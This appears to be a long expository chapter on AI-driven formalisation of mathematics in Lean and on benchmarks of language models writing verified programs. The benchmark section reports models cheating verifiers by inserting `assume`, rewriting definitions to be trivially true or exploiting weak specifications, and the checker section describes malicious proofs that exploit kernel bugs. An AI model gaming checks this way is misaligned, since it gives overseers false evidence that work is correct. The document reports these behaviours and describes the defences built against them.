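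Anyone can submit statements, so some will be wrong. For each project, a person has to confirm the goal, the definitions behind it and the main intermediate lemmas. Agents may add other lemmas without review. To help people who don't read Lean, a separate agent that has not seen the source translates each statement back into ordinary mathematics, and the person compares the translation with the source. This makes the review easier, but the translation may contain mistakes, so the review still requires judgment.

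Chen and colleagues list four projects that contributors completed in the summer of 2026, along with an earlier project in which one organisation ran a large swarm of agents.

| Source text | Lines of Lean | Agents | Days | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combinatorics textbook (central swarm) | 130,000 | 30,000 | 7 | $100,000 |
| *Bandit Algorithms* (textbook) | 151,000 | 6 | 13 | $400 |
| Paper on exact matrix completion | 81,000 | 9 | 16 | $600 |
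| A theorem in complexity theory | 55,000 | 3 | 8 | $400 |
| *Introduction to Linear Optimization* (textbook) | 17,000 | 4 | 7 | $200 |

The costs in the table are not comparable, because the first is an estimate at metered prices and the others count a subscription of about $200 a month for each human contributor. The later projects also used stronger models, so we cannot tell from the table how much of the saving came from the platform. Still, the projects show that a few people with ordinary subscriptions can now formalise a textbook. Swarms of agents have also grown. In *Formalizing Mathematics at Scale*, Rammal, Patel and colleagues (2026) used thousands of agents to build a library of formalised textbooks.

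### Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days

Fermat's Last Theorem states that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive integers when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995. Since 2024, Buzzard has led a project to formalise a more modern proof, with public funding of £1 million over five years. In August 2026, Anthropic's model Claude completed a Lean proof in eleven days. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* gives a timeline with excerpts from Claude's reasoning. Claude selected most of the excerpts, and Anthropic did not independently verify their mathematical claims.

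The source text was Henri Darmon, Fred Diamond and Richard Taylor's exposition of Wiles's argument. The argument starts from a supposed solution with a prime exponent p and builds an elliptic curve from it, called the Frey curve. Wiles's method shows that this curve is modular, meaning it corresponds to a modular form, a highly symmetric function. A theorem of Barry Mazur rules out an exceptional case. Kenneth Ribet's theorem then produces a modular form of a particularly simple type, called level 2 and weight 2, but no such form has the required properties, so the supposed solution cannot exist.

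Claude's first attempts failed. Anthropic reports that the agents had some early success, then lost track of the project's state and stopped cooperating effectively. The failed attempts still supplied about 7 percent of the final proof, not counting boilerplate. *Prove2Me* (2026), the project page from Columbia's DAPLab, adds that agents duplicated one another's work.

The successful run used a new set-up based on Prove2Me. Dozens of agents chose their next tasks from its dependency graph and searched its plain-language descriptions for results they could reuse. The model, an internal one roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1, produced about six billion output tokens. People wrote the one-line goal and no other Lean, but they sometimes suggested priorities, such as finishing Mazur's theorem soon. The agents also had Mathlib, the opening steps of the Imperial College blueprint and 106 files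 adapted from two human projects.

Even the agents found their progress hard to predict. On the morning of the fifth day, their shared plan allowed one to three weeks for the rest of Mazur's theorem, and they finished it that evening. On the tenth day, a step estimated to take "weeks" took two hours and sixteen minutes, mainly because an earlier proof already contained the hard part. Ribet's theorem and the central step of Wiles's argument stayed open until the last minute of the run.

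On Prove2Me, a person normally confirms the important statements. In the Fermat run, Claude agents wrote the statements and usually checked that each was true before other agents tried to prove it. Anthropic says this caught several false statements early, though it doesn't give a rate. On the ninth day, an agent found that a statement was false as written. The agents corrected it and proved the whole branch within three hours.

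The reviewers made mistakes too. On the last morning, one agent approved a false lemma after arguing through a case in words. Another agent computed the same case and found a counterexample before anyone had started on a proof. That evening, about an hour and a half before the end, an agent objected to a second lemma that had passed review. The lemma assumed that if r times F equals r times G, then F equals G. This fails for the objects in question, as it does on a clock face, where doubling 1 and doubling 7 both give 2.

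These reviews saved effort, but the soundness of the final theorem did not depend on them. An agent can write a correct sketch that uses a false lemma, but nobody can prove that lemma (assuming that Lean's logic is consistent), so the theorem that depends on it stays unproved.

The platform's own check had a different gap. It tested each proof only against the statements it imported, so if two theorems had imported each other, both could have passed without establishing anything. After the run, the team recompiled all the proofs and then built them as a single Lean project, which depended only on Lean's three standard axioms. Comparator and an independent kernel also accepted the project.

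The finished proof contains 29,511 theorems, about 533,000 smaller lemmas and about 13 million lines of code, or 10.5 million without generated boilerplate. That is about six times as many lines as Mathlib, which has more than 750 contributors, according to *Machine-Checked Mathematics in the Age of AI*.

### Buzzard's assessment and the limits of the code

Buzzard compiled the code and ran comparator on it himself, and both succeeded. In a post on his blog, Xena's *FLT* (2026), he writes that the work says essentially nothing new about the mathematics. He had already been 99.9 percent sure of the theorem, and the formal proof faithfully follows the early literature. (The part based on Mazur's work covers only primes from 17 upwards, but earlier formal work by other people covers the smaller ones.)

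He did learn a lot about autoformalization. If agents can translate thousands of pages of literature in eleven days, he expects them to formalize new research as it appears and to expose papers that rely on results "known to the experts" but never written down. He is continuing his own project because he has promised to add basic objects of modern number theory to Mathlib and to produce a document that lets people explore the modern proof.

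The Fermat code serves neither purpose well. It takes nearly 20 times as long to compile as Mathlib, and a clean build needs almost six hours on a machine with 96 processor cores. Two weeks after the run, Anthropic asked Claude what would keep the code out of Mathlib, and the model gave a long list:

- The published files have no comments, and more than 900 exceed Mathlib's limit of 1,500 lines.
- The theorems named after Mazur, Ribet and others are restricted versions that cover only what this proof needs, while Mathlib wants general ones.
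- About two in five of the theorem statements inside the proof files repeat a statement from another file word for word. One basic lemma appears in more than 300 files.
- An upgrade of Lean and Mathlib changed 26 percent of the main proof files, and 19 percent needed individual repairs.

The run was possible because each proof was separate from the others, which let agents work in parallel. That separation also caused much of the duplication, because agents kept re-proving the same small facts.

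Buzzard told Anthropic that such code is now "robust enough to be built upon", since the upper layers of the proof rest on the lower ones. A few weeks later, he and his co-authors judged that the Fermat code probably has little lasting value. The two remarks are compatible because the agents could build on their own lemmas even though other mathematicians have little use for narrow, undocumented versions of famous theorems.

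Tau Ceti, another AI-built Lean library, is designed to avoid this outcome. People control the roadmaps that direct its agents, contributions go through review, and an automated process updates the library as Mathlib changes.

### The Stacks Project

On 4 November 2026, Axiom Math released a Lean version of the full mathematical development of the Stacks Project, an online reference for algebraic geometry that Johan de Jong of Columbia University began in 2005. Mehta's *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics* gives the size as 7,654 pages of text and about 16 million lines of code. The company was founded in March 2025, so the work took at most twenty months.

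Carina Hong, Axiom Math's chief executive, told Mehta that definitions must not "fight with each other", and that the team had not been sure the project would work. The company gave its agents a loose hierarchy and let them find tasks to do in parallel. Initially, one of its Lean experts taught them what good library code looks like. Axiom Math's *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean* contrasts the Stacks library with the company's formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, released a week earlier. The earlier project aimed to prove a single theorem, whereas the library consists of thousands of definitions and lemmas for others to import.

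Lean has checked all the proofs, but people have reviewed only part of the code. According to the project's website, also from Axiom Math, the library has two parts. StacksCore contains code that a person has compared with the original text and brought up to Mathlib's standards. StacksFrontier contains code written by agents that nobody has yet reviewed in this way, and the company invites volunteers to help with it.

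The review matters because unreviewed statements may be inaccurate translations, even when they have been proved. Chen and colleagues cite an audit of AI-formalised mathematics in which only about 43 percent of the proved statements were faithful to their source. The audit covered different material, so it is weak evidence of the error rate in StacksFrontier.

A library also has to be useful to people who did not build it. Inc. Russia reported later in the month that Axiom Math had used its own formal library in a new proof of a theorem that Pierre Deligne proved in 1974. This is an early example of reuse, though by the company that built the library, and the new proof had not yet gone through full independent checking.

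### How far the comparison with world models goes

A world model of a chemical plant would also need a large body of consistent definitions for fluids, valves, sensors and operators. The Fermat and Stacks projects are good evidence that agents can write and connect formal definitions on that scale. This greatly weakens the argument that a detailed formal model would take too much specialist labour to write.

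However, the agents had excellent texts to translate. *This Wikipedia of Algebraic Geometry Will Forever Be Incomplete. That’s the Point* (Martineau, 2022) describes de Jong's fifteen years of work on the Stacks Project, which had by then passed 7,000 pages. The project now has more than 650 contributors. Every theorem in it comes with its assumptions, a proof and references to the results it depends on. Experts had already settled nearly every definition, and readers had been correcting mistakes for years. Engineering manuals and physics textbooks contain much of what a plant model needs, but they leave many assumptions unstated and cannot list everything that might go wrong at a particular site.

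Mathematicians also know many theorems that ought to follow from a definition. If agents define a modular curve wrongly, some standard result about modular curves will probably be false under that definition, and the attempt to prove it will fail. A wrong world model may not make any proof fail. In the tank example, the false assumption that inflow never exceeds 1 unit made the safety theorem easier to prove.

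Fermat's Last Theorem was also a favourable case because its statement mentions only whole numbers, addition and powers. A bad definition of a modular form could have stopped the agents from finishing, but it could not have changed the meaning of the theorem they proved, so a reader can safely ignore almost all of the 13 million lines. A safety theorem is a claim about the world model, so anyone who relies on it also has to check the model's definitions, and a model of a whole plant could have thousands. The reviewers of StacksFrontier face a task of similar size, but they can compare each definition with a page of the Stacks Project.

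## New theorems released as Lean code, and how outsiders checked them

In the autumn of 2026, AI systems produced Lean proofs of statements that nobody had proved before. The most famous was the Riemann Hypothesis, whose discoverer published the proof only as Lean code, so confidence in the result depends heavily on Lean's checker. People had shown that summer that the checker could accept a proof of something false. A bug in Lean could have invalidated the formal proofs in the Fermat and Stacks libraries without changing anyone's mind about the mathematics, because mathematicians already believed those theorems.

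### Faults in the checkers

A soundness bug is a fault that lets a proof checker accept a proof of a false statement. One such proof makes every statement provable, because any statement follows from a contradiction. Two soundness bugs in Lean's kernel became known within a week of each other in July 2026.

Patrick Hulin found a bug in Lean with the help of OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol. A Lean file can contain programs that run while Lean processes the file, and a malicious program could use the bug to make the kernel accept any theorem. According to Lean's (2026) release notes for the corrected version, published on 22 July, the program had to run in the same process as the kernel, where it could already bypass the kernel's checks by cruder methods. The bug did not affect comparator, the recommended tool for checking untrusted proofs.

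The other bug was more serious. On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture is that any positive whole number will eventually reach 1 if you keep halving it when it is even and tripling it and adding 1 when it is odd. Every starting number that anyone has tried does reach 1, but nobody knows whether all of them do. Kumar's file contained no `sorry`, and Lean accepted it.

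In *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, posted on the forum Tildes, skybrian quotes the Lean team's account of what followed. Kiran Gopinathan reduced the file to a short proof of a contradiction and reported it on 28 July. The team pushed a fix one hour later and released a corrected version the same day. The kernel had skipped a check on part of one unusual kind of definition. Lean's ordinary front end performs that check, so an honest user would not have encountered the bug, but a program can send a definition straight to the kernel. The team found a flaw in the code that implements Lean's logic but none in the logic itself.

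Kumar's file also passed an older version of nanoda, an independent Lean kernel that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust. That version had a bug unrelated to the official kernel's. Jeremy Chen had reported it, and a corrected version had been out for a week. The false proof contained an expression that the official kernel never checked and that the older nanoda checked but wrongly approved. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence, though he can't rule out that the AI model had seen the report about nanoda. Joachim Breitner, who reviewed the fix, suggested that models had become strong enough to find such bugs.

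Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* describes a different kind of fault, which the security company found while trying out GPT-5.6 as a code reviewer. Lean can evaluate an expression from its logical definition, or it can compile the expression to machine code and run it, which is usually much faster. For one function that handles text, the two methods gave different answers in an extreme case. The company derived a contradiction from the two answers and used it to "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines, which Lean marked as accepted with blue ticks.

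The kernel worked correctly here. The command `native_decide` makes Lean accept the answer from compiled code and record an extra axiom, which `#print axioms` listed. The Lean developers merged a fix for the memory problem about three hours after the report and removed the remaining disagreement within five days.

### Checking a proof from a stranger

Each precaution outsiders take guards against some of these faults but not others. Listing the axioms exposes the trick with compiled code, but it does not reliably expose a kernel bug, because a proof that exploits such a bug doesn't need an extra axiom.

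Outsiders can also check a Lean project without running its code. cr.yp.to's *Verifying leangoppa* (2023) warned that malicious code anywhere in a project can spoil the verification or destroy files. To avoid this, somebody compiles the project once and exports the definitions, statements and proof terms to a file that contains only data, and other people run their checkers on that file. This defeats Hulin's attack, which needed a program running beside the kernel, but not Kumar's, because the faulty definition was part of the data.

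The main protection against bugs in a kernel is a second kernel. Besides the official kernel, written in C++, Lean has nanoda, lean4lean, nanobruijn and others, and a disagreement between two kernels exposes bugs that neither would catch alone (Lean 2026, slides). The protection depends on how independent the kernels are. lean4lean is written in Lean, but it handles the relevant definitions with code translated from the official kernel, and it had the same bug. nanoda's author had written his own version, so Kumar's file could get past nanoda only through a separate bug. The notes on the corrected version therefore include advice to update nanoda as well, for people who check possibly malicious proofs (Lean 2026).

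None of this helps if the file proves the wrong theorem. An author who wanted to cheat could define a new function, call it "zeta", and prove something trivial about it under a famous name. Comparator guards against this by checking that the theorem and the definitions it uses match the user's trusted file. It still relies on kernels to check the proof, so the Collatz bug could get past it too.

### Navier–Stokes and the wording of a prize

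The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for each of seven problems that it selected in 2000. One concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how a fluid moves:

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = νΔu − ∇p + f,  ∇·u = 0

Here u is the velocity at each point, p is the pressure, ν is the viscosity (internal friction), and f is any outside force. The left side of the first equation is the acceleration of a small piece of fluid, and the right side adds up the forces on it. The second equation means that the fluid doesn't compress. Jean Leray showed in 1934 that a smooth flow stays smooth for at least a short time. Nobody knew whether it stays smooth forever or can "blow up", meaning that the velocity becomes infinite somewhere after a finite time.

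On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had proved blow-up, and Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reported the result the same day. About 10,000 AI agents worked on the problem for some 88 hours and produced about 130 billion tokens, according to Live Science's *'Why would you ruin your career?'*. OpenAI's representatives estimated that a similar effort would have cost a customer $15 million.

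The Lean version runs to hundreds of thousands of lines. Members of the Lean community checked it with verifiers they had built themselves, and it passed. Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, describes this in the Superinteressante interview *Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática*. The article adds that mathematicians are still debating whether the proof answers the original question.

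The debate is about f, the external force in the Navier–Stokes equations. The official description of the problem, by the mathematician Charles Fefferman, lists four statements, and proving any one of them qualifies for the prize.

- Statements A and B set the force to zero and claim that a smooth flow always stays smooth, in infinite space (A) or in a box that repeats periodically (B).
- Statements C and D claim that some smooth starting flow, under some smooth force, breaks down. C is the version for infinite space and D the one for the periodic box.

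Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's breakthrough solution for the elusive Navier-Stokes problem overshadowed by plagiarism controversy* reports that OpenAI told Alpöge, who was working on related equations, that it had proved C and D. That would satisfy the wording of the prize description, but many mathematicians regard the harder case, without a force, as the real problem. A blow-up with f = 0 would also prove C or D, since zero is a smooth force. But A could still be true after a proof of C or D, because the prover can choose a force that makes the solution blow up.

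The two sides disagree about which question the prize committee should have asked. No proof checker can settle that, because they can agree about everything in the Lean file and still disagree about the question. Fefferman's text is careful, and specialists had been reading it for 26 years.

A second dispute was over credit. The night before OpenAI's announcement, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic mathematician working in his own time, had released three closely related results. Buckmaster accused OpenAI of taking up the problem after hearing of their work, and said that its researcher Sébastien Bubeck had pressed him to drop Alpöge as a co-author. Bubeck called the allegations "false and inflammatory", according to Hindustan Times' *For 90 years, nobody could prove fluid equations always work*. Both efforts used Lean, according to Computational Complexity's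 *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026). On 15 August, Buckmaster and Alpöge had a proof of blow-up for the simpler Euler equations, which leave out friction. Buckmaster called the first draft "the most horrendous" he had read. Lean confirmed the result a week later, before the two had turned it into a readable paper.

On 20 November, Buckmaster and Alpöge posted a 79-page paper that claims blow-up without any force, which few people would dispute is the right question to study. Faisal (2026), in *AI Helped Claim the 'Real' Navier-Stokes Proof*, points out that the paper depends on a numerical calculation that they had not released. Outsiders therefore could not yet check the claim.

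Even a complete proof of blow-up would be a result about the equations, not about real water. The equations treat a fluid as one continuous substance, although it consists of separate molecules, and a blow-up marks a point where that description fails. Engineers have used the equations successfully for a century without knowing whether such points exist. They would learn something about a limit of their model from such a proof, but they would still need measurements to find where the model stops being accurate.

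### The October manuscripts

On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts by the same unreleased model that had worked on Navier–Stokes. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* counts 706 significant results and says that mathematicians now call the event "The Drop". Many of the manuscripts came with Lean proofs, but OpenAI warned that results without one could contain errors, so the total combines formally proved results with less certain ones.

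*A Quasi-Riemann Is Not the Riemann*, by kwnorton, traces how far the review of two manuscripts on the Riemann zeta function had got. The Riemann Hypothesis states that all the function's nontrivial zeros have real part 1/2. Both manuscripts claim weaker results. One claims that no nontrivial zero has real part above 7/8, and the other claims a weaker bound of 11/12. Because the zeros are symmetric about the line with real part 1/2, a bound of 7/8 would confine their real parts to between 1/8 and 7/8.

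OpenAI said that the work on zeta had not followed the company's standard procedure, and people had edited the 11/12 manuscript to make it readable. Alexander Dunn of Georgia Tech, whose earlier techniques contributed to the result, said on 22 October that he believed the manuscript was correct. He and other mathematicians were still going through its argument and sources more than two weeks after the release. A few weeks later, a much stronger result about the same function passed its main checks in a day.

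### The Riemann Hypothesis

For real numbers s greater than 1, the zeta function is the sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

Mathematicians extend the zeta function to every complex number except 1. The extended function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and these are called the trivial zeros. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann proposed that every other zero has real part 1/2, which is now called the Riemann hypothesis. The positions of the zeros determine how far the number of primes can differ from a smooth estimate, and if the hypothesis is true, the error is about as small as it can be. For example, there are about 37.6 billion primes up to a trillion, and the hypothesis implies that the estimate is off by at most about 1.1 million. Many theorems in number theory assume the hypothesis or a generalisation of it.

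On 20 November 2026, Alpöge posted a four-page note on his personal website in which he said that he and Claude had found a proof. He released it with 17,374,215 lines of Lean in 175,187 files, somewhat more than Claude's Fermat proof. He published no readable proof. The Hindustan Times reports that he said a written version would be useless to readers because the machine-generated draft ran to more than 250,000 pages.

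thezvi, in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes the note at length. Its timeline starts on 6 October, with an OpenAI announcement about a technique of the Soviet mathematician Sergei Stepanov, and ends on 16 November. In 1969, Stepanov found a new proof of a similar statement for curves over finite number systems, where the task is to bound the number of points on a curve. His method constructs a function that vanishes at every one of these points, M times over at each. A function of degree D has at most D zeros, counted with repetition, so the curve has at most D/M points. A large M gives a strong bound.

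"Vanishing M times" is a notion from calculus, which is an obstacle because there is no obvious way to differentiate a whole number. Alpöge substitutes a chain of theta lifts, which are transformations between families of highly symmetric functions. Each lift imitates one of the M repetitions. According to the note, Alpöge brought the problem into this setting, and Claude then worked out the decisive steps, including the length of the chain. For a weighted count of the primes up to X, Claude proposed a chain of length √X.

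Alpöge, who wrote this sketch, warned that he was not yet an expert in the parts that Claude had worked out, and that his account of them, which drew on a machine-written summary, "might make zero sense". He referred doubters to the Lean code.

### One day of checking

The statement to check was already public. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, describe how they built up the theory of the zeta function in Mathlib, including a formal statement of the hypothesis. With the layout slightly changed and comments added, it is:

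```lean
def RiemannHypothesis : Prop :=
  ∀ s : ℂ, riemannZeta s = 0 →       -- wherever zeta is zero,
    (¬∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1)) →   -- apart from -2, -4, -6, ...
    s ≠ 1 →                          -- and the excluded point 1,
    s.re = 1 / 2                     -- the real part is 1/2
```

A number theorist who has never used Lean can follow this in a few minutes. The meaning also depends on Mathlib's definition of `riemannZeta`, but Loeffler and Stoll's project had already used its definitions in a proof of Dirichlet's theorem, a classical result about primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15. That proof would probably have exposed a badly wrong definition.

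On 21 November, the Lean and Mathlib communities issued a joint statement, which IT之家's *Anthropic 数学家 AI 攻克黎曼猜想？* (2026) prints in full. The Mathlib Initiative and the non-profit that develops Lean endorsed it. The statement expressed "full confidence" in the proof, based on four criteria from a post published on Kevin Buzzard's blog eight days before the release.

- The statement is correct. It is Mathlib's own, and experts in Lean and in number theory had examined it.
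- The library compiles. Dozens of people had compiled it without errors and obtained the same export file.
- The code proves that statement. Volunteers wrote a separate file that contains the hypothesis and imports only Mathlib. Comparator and a second tool, con-leche, both confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matches it exactly.
- The proof is valid. Several checkers in different programming languages accepted it, and they worked from the inert export.

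Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published a log of his own checks. HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* gives the running times.

| Checker | What distinguishes it | Result in Sutherland's log |
|---|---|---|
| Lean's official kernel | The reference version | Accepted all 175,187 modules; a recheck of the full export was still running on 22 November |
| nanoda | Independent, written in Rust | Accepted the full export in 27 minutes 42 seconds |
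| con-leche | Comes with a proof of its own soundness | Accepted the full export in 3 minutes 15 seconds |
| lean4lean | Written in Lean, partly a translation of the official kernel | Accepted all modules, five of them only after he raised a limit on computation |

The joint statement counts the official kernel among the checkers that had accepted the export, but the Russian technology site iXBT reported a day later that Sutherland's run of it was unfinished. Someone else may have finished a run first, which would explain this small discrepancy. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reports that, according to the log, the five main theorems use only Lean's three standard axioms. As a further check on the definitions, Sutherland tested whether the proof yields other statements known to be equivalent to the hypothesis.

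con-leche and a related checker, con-ron, are the most interesting additions since July. Each comes with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false theorem, provided that ordinary set theory is consistent. That covers two worries at once. If Lean's logic contained a contradiction that a clever proof could exploit, or if the checker's code left out a test as the official kernel's did, the soundness proof should have failed. People who run con-leche still trust the compiler and the hardware, and the fault that Trail of Bits found is a reminder that compiled code can differ from its definition. But they trust those for all their other software too.

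Understanding AI concludes that the proof could be wrong only if all the checkers had unnoticed bugs at the same time. This is possible in principle, since two kernels both wrongly accepted Kumar's file in July. But one of those kernels was out of date, and neither had a soundness proof. A hidden error of this sort in the Riemann proof now looks very unlikely.

### Understanding and the prize

Few people had expected this so soon. Thirty-five days before Alpöge's announcement, Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, had suggested "maybe 2050" for a proof, according to thezvi.

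By late November, mathematicians were confident that the proof was correct but had only begun to understand why it works. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo had circulated a draft explaining its methods. Alpöge said he intended to understand the argument and "to write it properly", and he expected others to simplify it massively. Understanding AI judged the proof too long and rough for anyone to say whether it contained ideas that would help elsewhere. In September, after the Navier–Stokes result, Tao had feared that companies would use AI to produce answers without the insight that often matters more to mathematicians, and would keep their failed attempts private, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Claims 'Internal AI Model' Just Cracked A $1 Million Math Mystery*.

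The checked theorem covers the zeta function and its closest relatives, the Dirichlet L-functions, but not the wider families of functions for which mathematicians make similar conjectures. Alpöge expects his method to extend to some of those families.

The Clay institute's website still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November. The institute's rules require publication in a qualifying outlet, a wait of at least two years, and general acceptance by mathematicians. A Lean file may speed up acceptance, but someone will presumably have to write a paper first. Alessandro Maria Masullo has written a separate manuscript without AI. He says it is far from ready, and at about 940 pages it will take human referees a long time to check.

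### What outsiders still had to trust

| Result | Where the statement came from | What outsiders took on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes with a force | Fefferman's prize description | That the Lean version matches it, and that the forced case is the one worth asking about |
| Navier–Stokes without a force | The question most mathematicians had in mind | An unpublished calculation |
| October manuscripts without Lean proofs | The manuscripts themselves | The whole argument, until experts had read it |
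| Riemann Hypothesis | Mathlib, before the proof existed | Mathlib's definitions, set theory, compilers and hardware |

The Riemann Hypothesis has the fewest doubtful items because people with no stake in the proof had written its statement more than a year earlier, and number theorists had agreed on its meaning for over a century. The statement was also short, as is common for famous problems. A collection from the American Institute of Mathematics states several of them, including this one, in a line or two of Lean each. As with Fermat's Last Theorem, readers could judge the claim without reading the proof.

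A safety specification is unlikely to start with these advantages. Comparator needs a trusted file to compare with, and no library contains a statement that a given chemical plant is safe, so somebody has to write one for that plant. If the company that wants the certificate writes it, or has an AI system write it, the statement and the proof come from the same source, and a match between them provides little assurance.

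The specification may also be long. "The level stays between 0 and 10" fits on one line because the level is the only quantity in the tank that can go wrong. A specification that also protects the cellar below, the operators and the river outside needs definitions of flooding, exposure and acceptable pollution. Unlike the definition of zeta, these definitions have hardly any known theorems to test them against.

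In a smaller case, the company Succinct used Claude to write most of a Lean proof that VEIL, a cryptographic protocol, is secure. *VEIL*, by Dalal, Hemo and colleagues, comes with a separate document to help people compare the Lean statements with the paper that defines the protocol. The researchers caution that nothing formally guarantees that the statements match the paper or any running software, and that the match "must be audited by humans". These auditors can at least check the statements against exact definitions in a paper, but people writing a first safety specification for a plant would have no such paper.

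## Benchmarks of language models writing verified programs

Specifications for small programs are easier to study than those for a chemical plant, because researchers can write hundreds of tasks with reference answers. They can measure how often a language model writes a correct specification and, separately, how often it proves that a program meets the specification. In early 2025, the proofs were by far the harder part. By 2026, the best models completed nearly all the proofs in several benchmarks, and wrong or ambiguous specifications caused many of the remaining failures.

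### A Dafny example and the feedback loop

The Dafny method below returns the largest element of an array.

```dafny
method Largest(a: array<int>) returns (m: int)
  requires a.Length > 0                                // the array is not empty
  ensures forall k :: 0 <= k < a.Length ==> m >= a[k]  // m is at least every element
  ensures exists k :: 0 <= k < a.Length && m == a[k]   // m is one of the elements
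{
  m := a[0];
  var i := 1;
  while i < a.Length
    invariant 1 <= i <= a.Length
    invariant forall k :: 0 <= k < i ==> m >= a[k]
    invariant exists k :: 0 <= k < i && m == a[k]
  {
    if a[i] > m { m := a[i]; }
    i := i + 1;
  }
}
```

The `requires` and `ensures` lines are the specification. The `invariant` lines have no effect when the program runs, but Dafny needs them for the proof. On the array [3, 9, 4], the loop makes two passes:

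| Point in the run | i | m | Elements covered so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the loop | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| After the first pass | 2 | 9 | 3, 9 |
| After the second pass | 3 | 9 | 3, 9, 4 |

In every row, m is the largest element covered so far, as the last two invariants require. Dafny checks the starting values and one arbitrary pass through the loop, which covers every array without the method being run. When the loop stops, i equals the length of the array, so the last two invariants are the same as the two `ensures` lines.

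Suppose a language model writes this method but leaves out the last invariant. The program is still correct, but Dafny reports that it could not prove the second `ensures` line, because it uses only the invariants to work out what is true after a loop. The model reads the error, adds the missing invariant and tries again.

*A Benchmark for Vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) uses a simple form of this loop. The model receives a file with holes where the code and proof belong. A script inserts the model's answers, rejects known tricks such as Dafny's `assume` command, and runs the verifier. If anything fails, the model gets the error messages and tries again, usually for up to five attempts in total.

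Newer systems add memory and more checks. *AxDafny* (Breen, Letson and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that has up to 20 attempts and keeps notes on what it learned from earlier ones. Before running Dafny, the system confirms that the original `requires` and `ensures` lines are still in the file. If the proof passes, a second model looks for subtler cheating, such as rewriting a definition so that it is always true.

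These checks stop the model from weakening the specification, but they are no help if its author made it too weak. Suppose the author of the example forgot the second `ensures` line, so that the result only has to be at least every element. A model could then add `m := m + 1;` after the loop. The method would return 10 for [3, 9, 4], although 10 is not in the array, and Dafny would still verify it for every nonempty array. (A method that returned 10 for every input would fail, because some arrays contain 11.)

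### Four tasks that share the name

Papers on "verified code generation" report success rates for quite different tasks.

| Task | The model receives | In the example, it writes |
|---|---|---|
| Add proof hints | Code and specification | The three `invariant` lines |
| Write verified code | Specification | Everything between the outer braces |
| Write the specification | A description in English | The `requires` and `ensures` lines |
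| Do all three | A description in English | The whole method |

Few benchmarks test specification writing. Of the eight that *P³* (2026) compares, three test only proof hints and three require code and proof. The other two, VERINA and CLEVER, also require the model to write the specification.

### Proof hints

Loughridge and colleagues released DafnyBench in 2024. They took 782 verified Dafny programs, many from GitHub, and removed the invariants and assertions for a model to restore. The best model at the time, Claude 3 Opus, succeeded on 68 percent.

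When Bursuc and colleagues repeated the test in 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 solved 89 percent of the tasks, and 96 percent were solved by at least one of the models they tried. Their widely quoted rise from 68 to 96 percent in just over a year compares one model's result with the combined result of several. The rise between single models is from 68 to 89 percent.

Breen and colleagues reached 92.7 percent on DafnyBench in 2026, leaving only 57 of its 782 programs unsolved, so the benchmark is close to saturated. The model they used, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 68.5 percent in a single try. The feedback loop therefore accounts for about a quarter of all the programs, and most of that gain came within the first five attempts. Small differences between papers mean little, because *DafnyPro* (2026), which reports 86 percent for its own system, warns that undetected cheating inflated some earlier scores.

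Those programs are mostly small, but *VeruSAGE-Bench* (2025) takes its 849 tasks from real systems software in Rust that people had already verified with Verus. Claude Opus 4.5 completed 94 percent of the proofs, at an average cost of $13.70 and 15 minutes each. On a harder set of 460 tasks without ready-made lemmas, it completed 87 percent, at $52 each. Given correct code and a correct specification, strong models can usually write the proof even for systems code, though not always cheaply.

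### Code and proof from a specification

Bursuc and colleagues define vericoding as using a language model to write code from a formal specification, along with a proof that the code meets it. They contrast this with "vibe coding", in which a model writes code from a loose description without a proof. Their benchmark has 12,504 specifications collected from existing verification benchmarks, Python exercises and the documentation of numerical libraries. They used language models to translate many of the tasks between Dafny, Verus and Lean.

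| Language | Specifications | Best single model | Solved by at least one of nine models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 3,029 | 67.5% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 82% |
| Verus | 2,334 | 30.9% (GPT-5) | 44% |
| Lean | 7,141 | 17.9% (GPT-5) | 27% |

People usually quote the figures in the last column, which, like the DafnyBench figure, combine results from several models. All the percentages exclude both tasks that failed quality checks and about 4,000 Lean tasks with weaker specifications.

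The Lean score rose sharply within a year. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (Yao, 2026) is a master's thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Yao picked 423 of the Lean tasks whose specifications came from more careful sources, and first repeated the 2025 procedure using newer models with reasoning switched off. GPT-5.4 solved 24.6 percent, hardly more than the 22.5 percent GPT-5 solved in 2025.

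Yao then let the models reason before answering, kept each conversation going between attempts, and added a tool for searching Mathlib. GPT-5.4 solved 95.0 percent of the tasks with 50 model calls per task. Gemini 3 Flash reached only 38 percent with the same tools and number of calls, so the model mattered as well as the new procedure. Yao also tried a more elaborate design, in which one agent directed several others to explore different partial proofs, but it solved 68 percent with the same number of calls.

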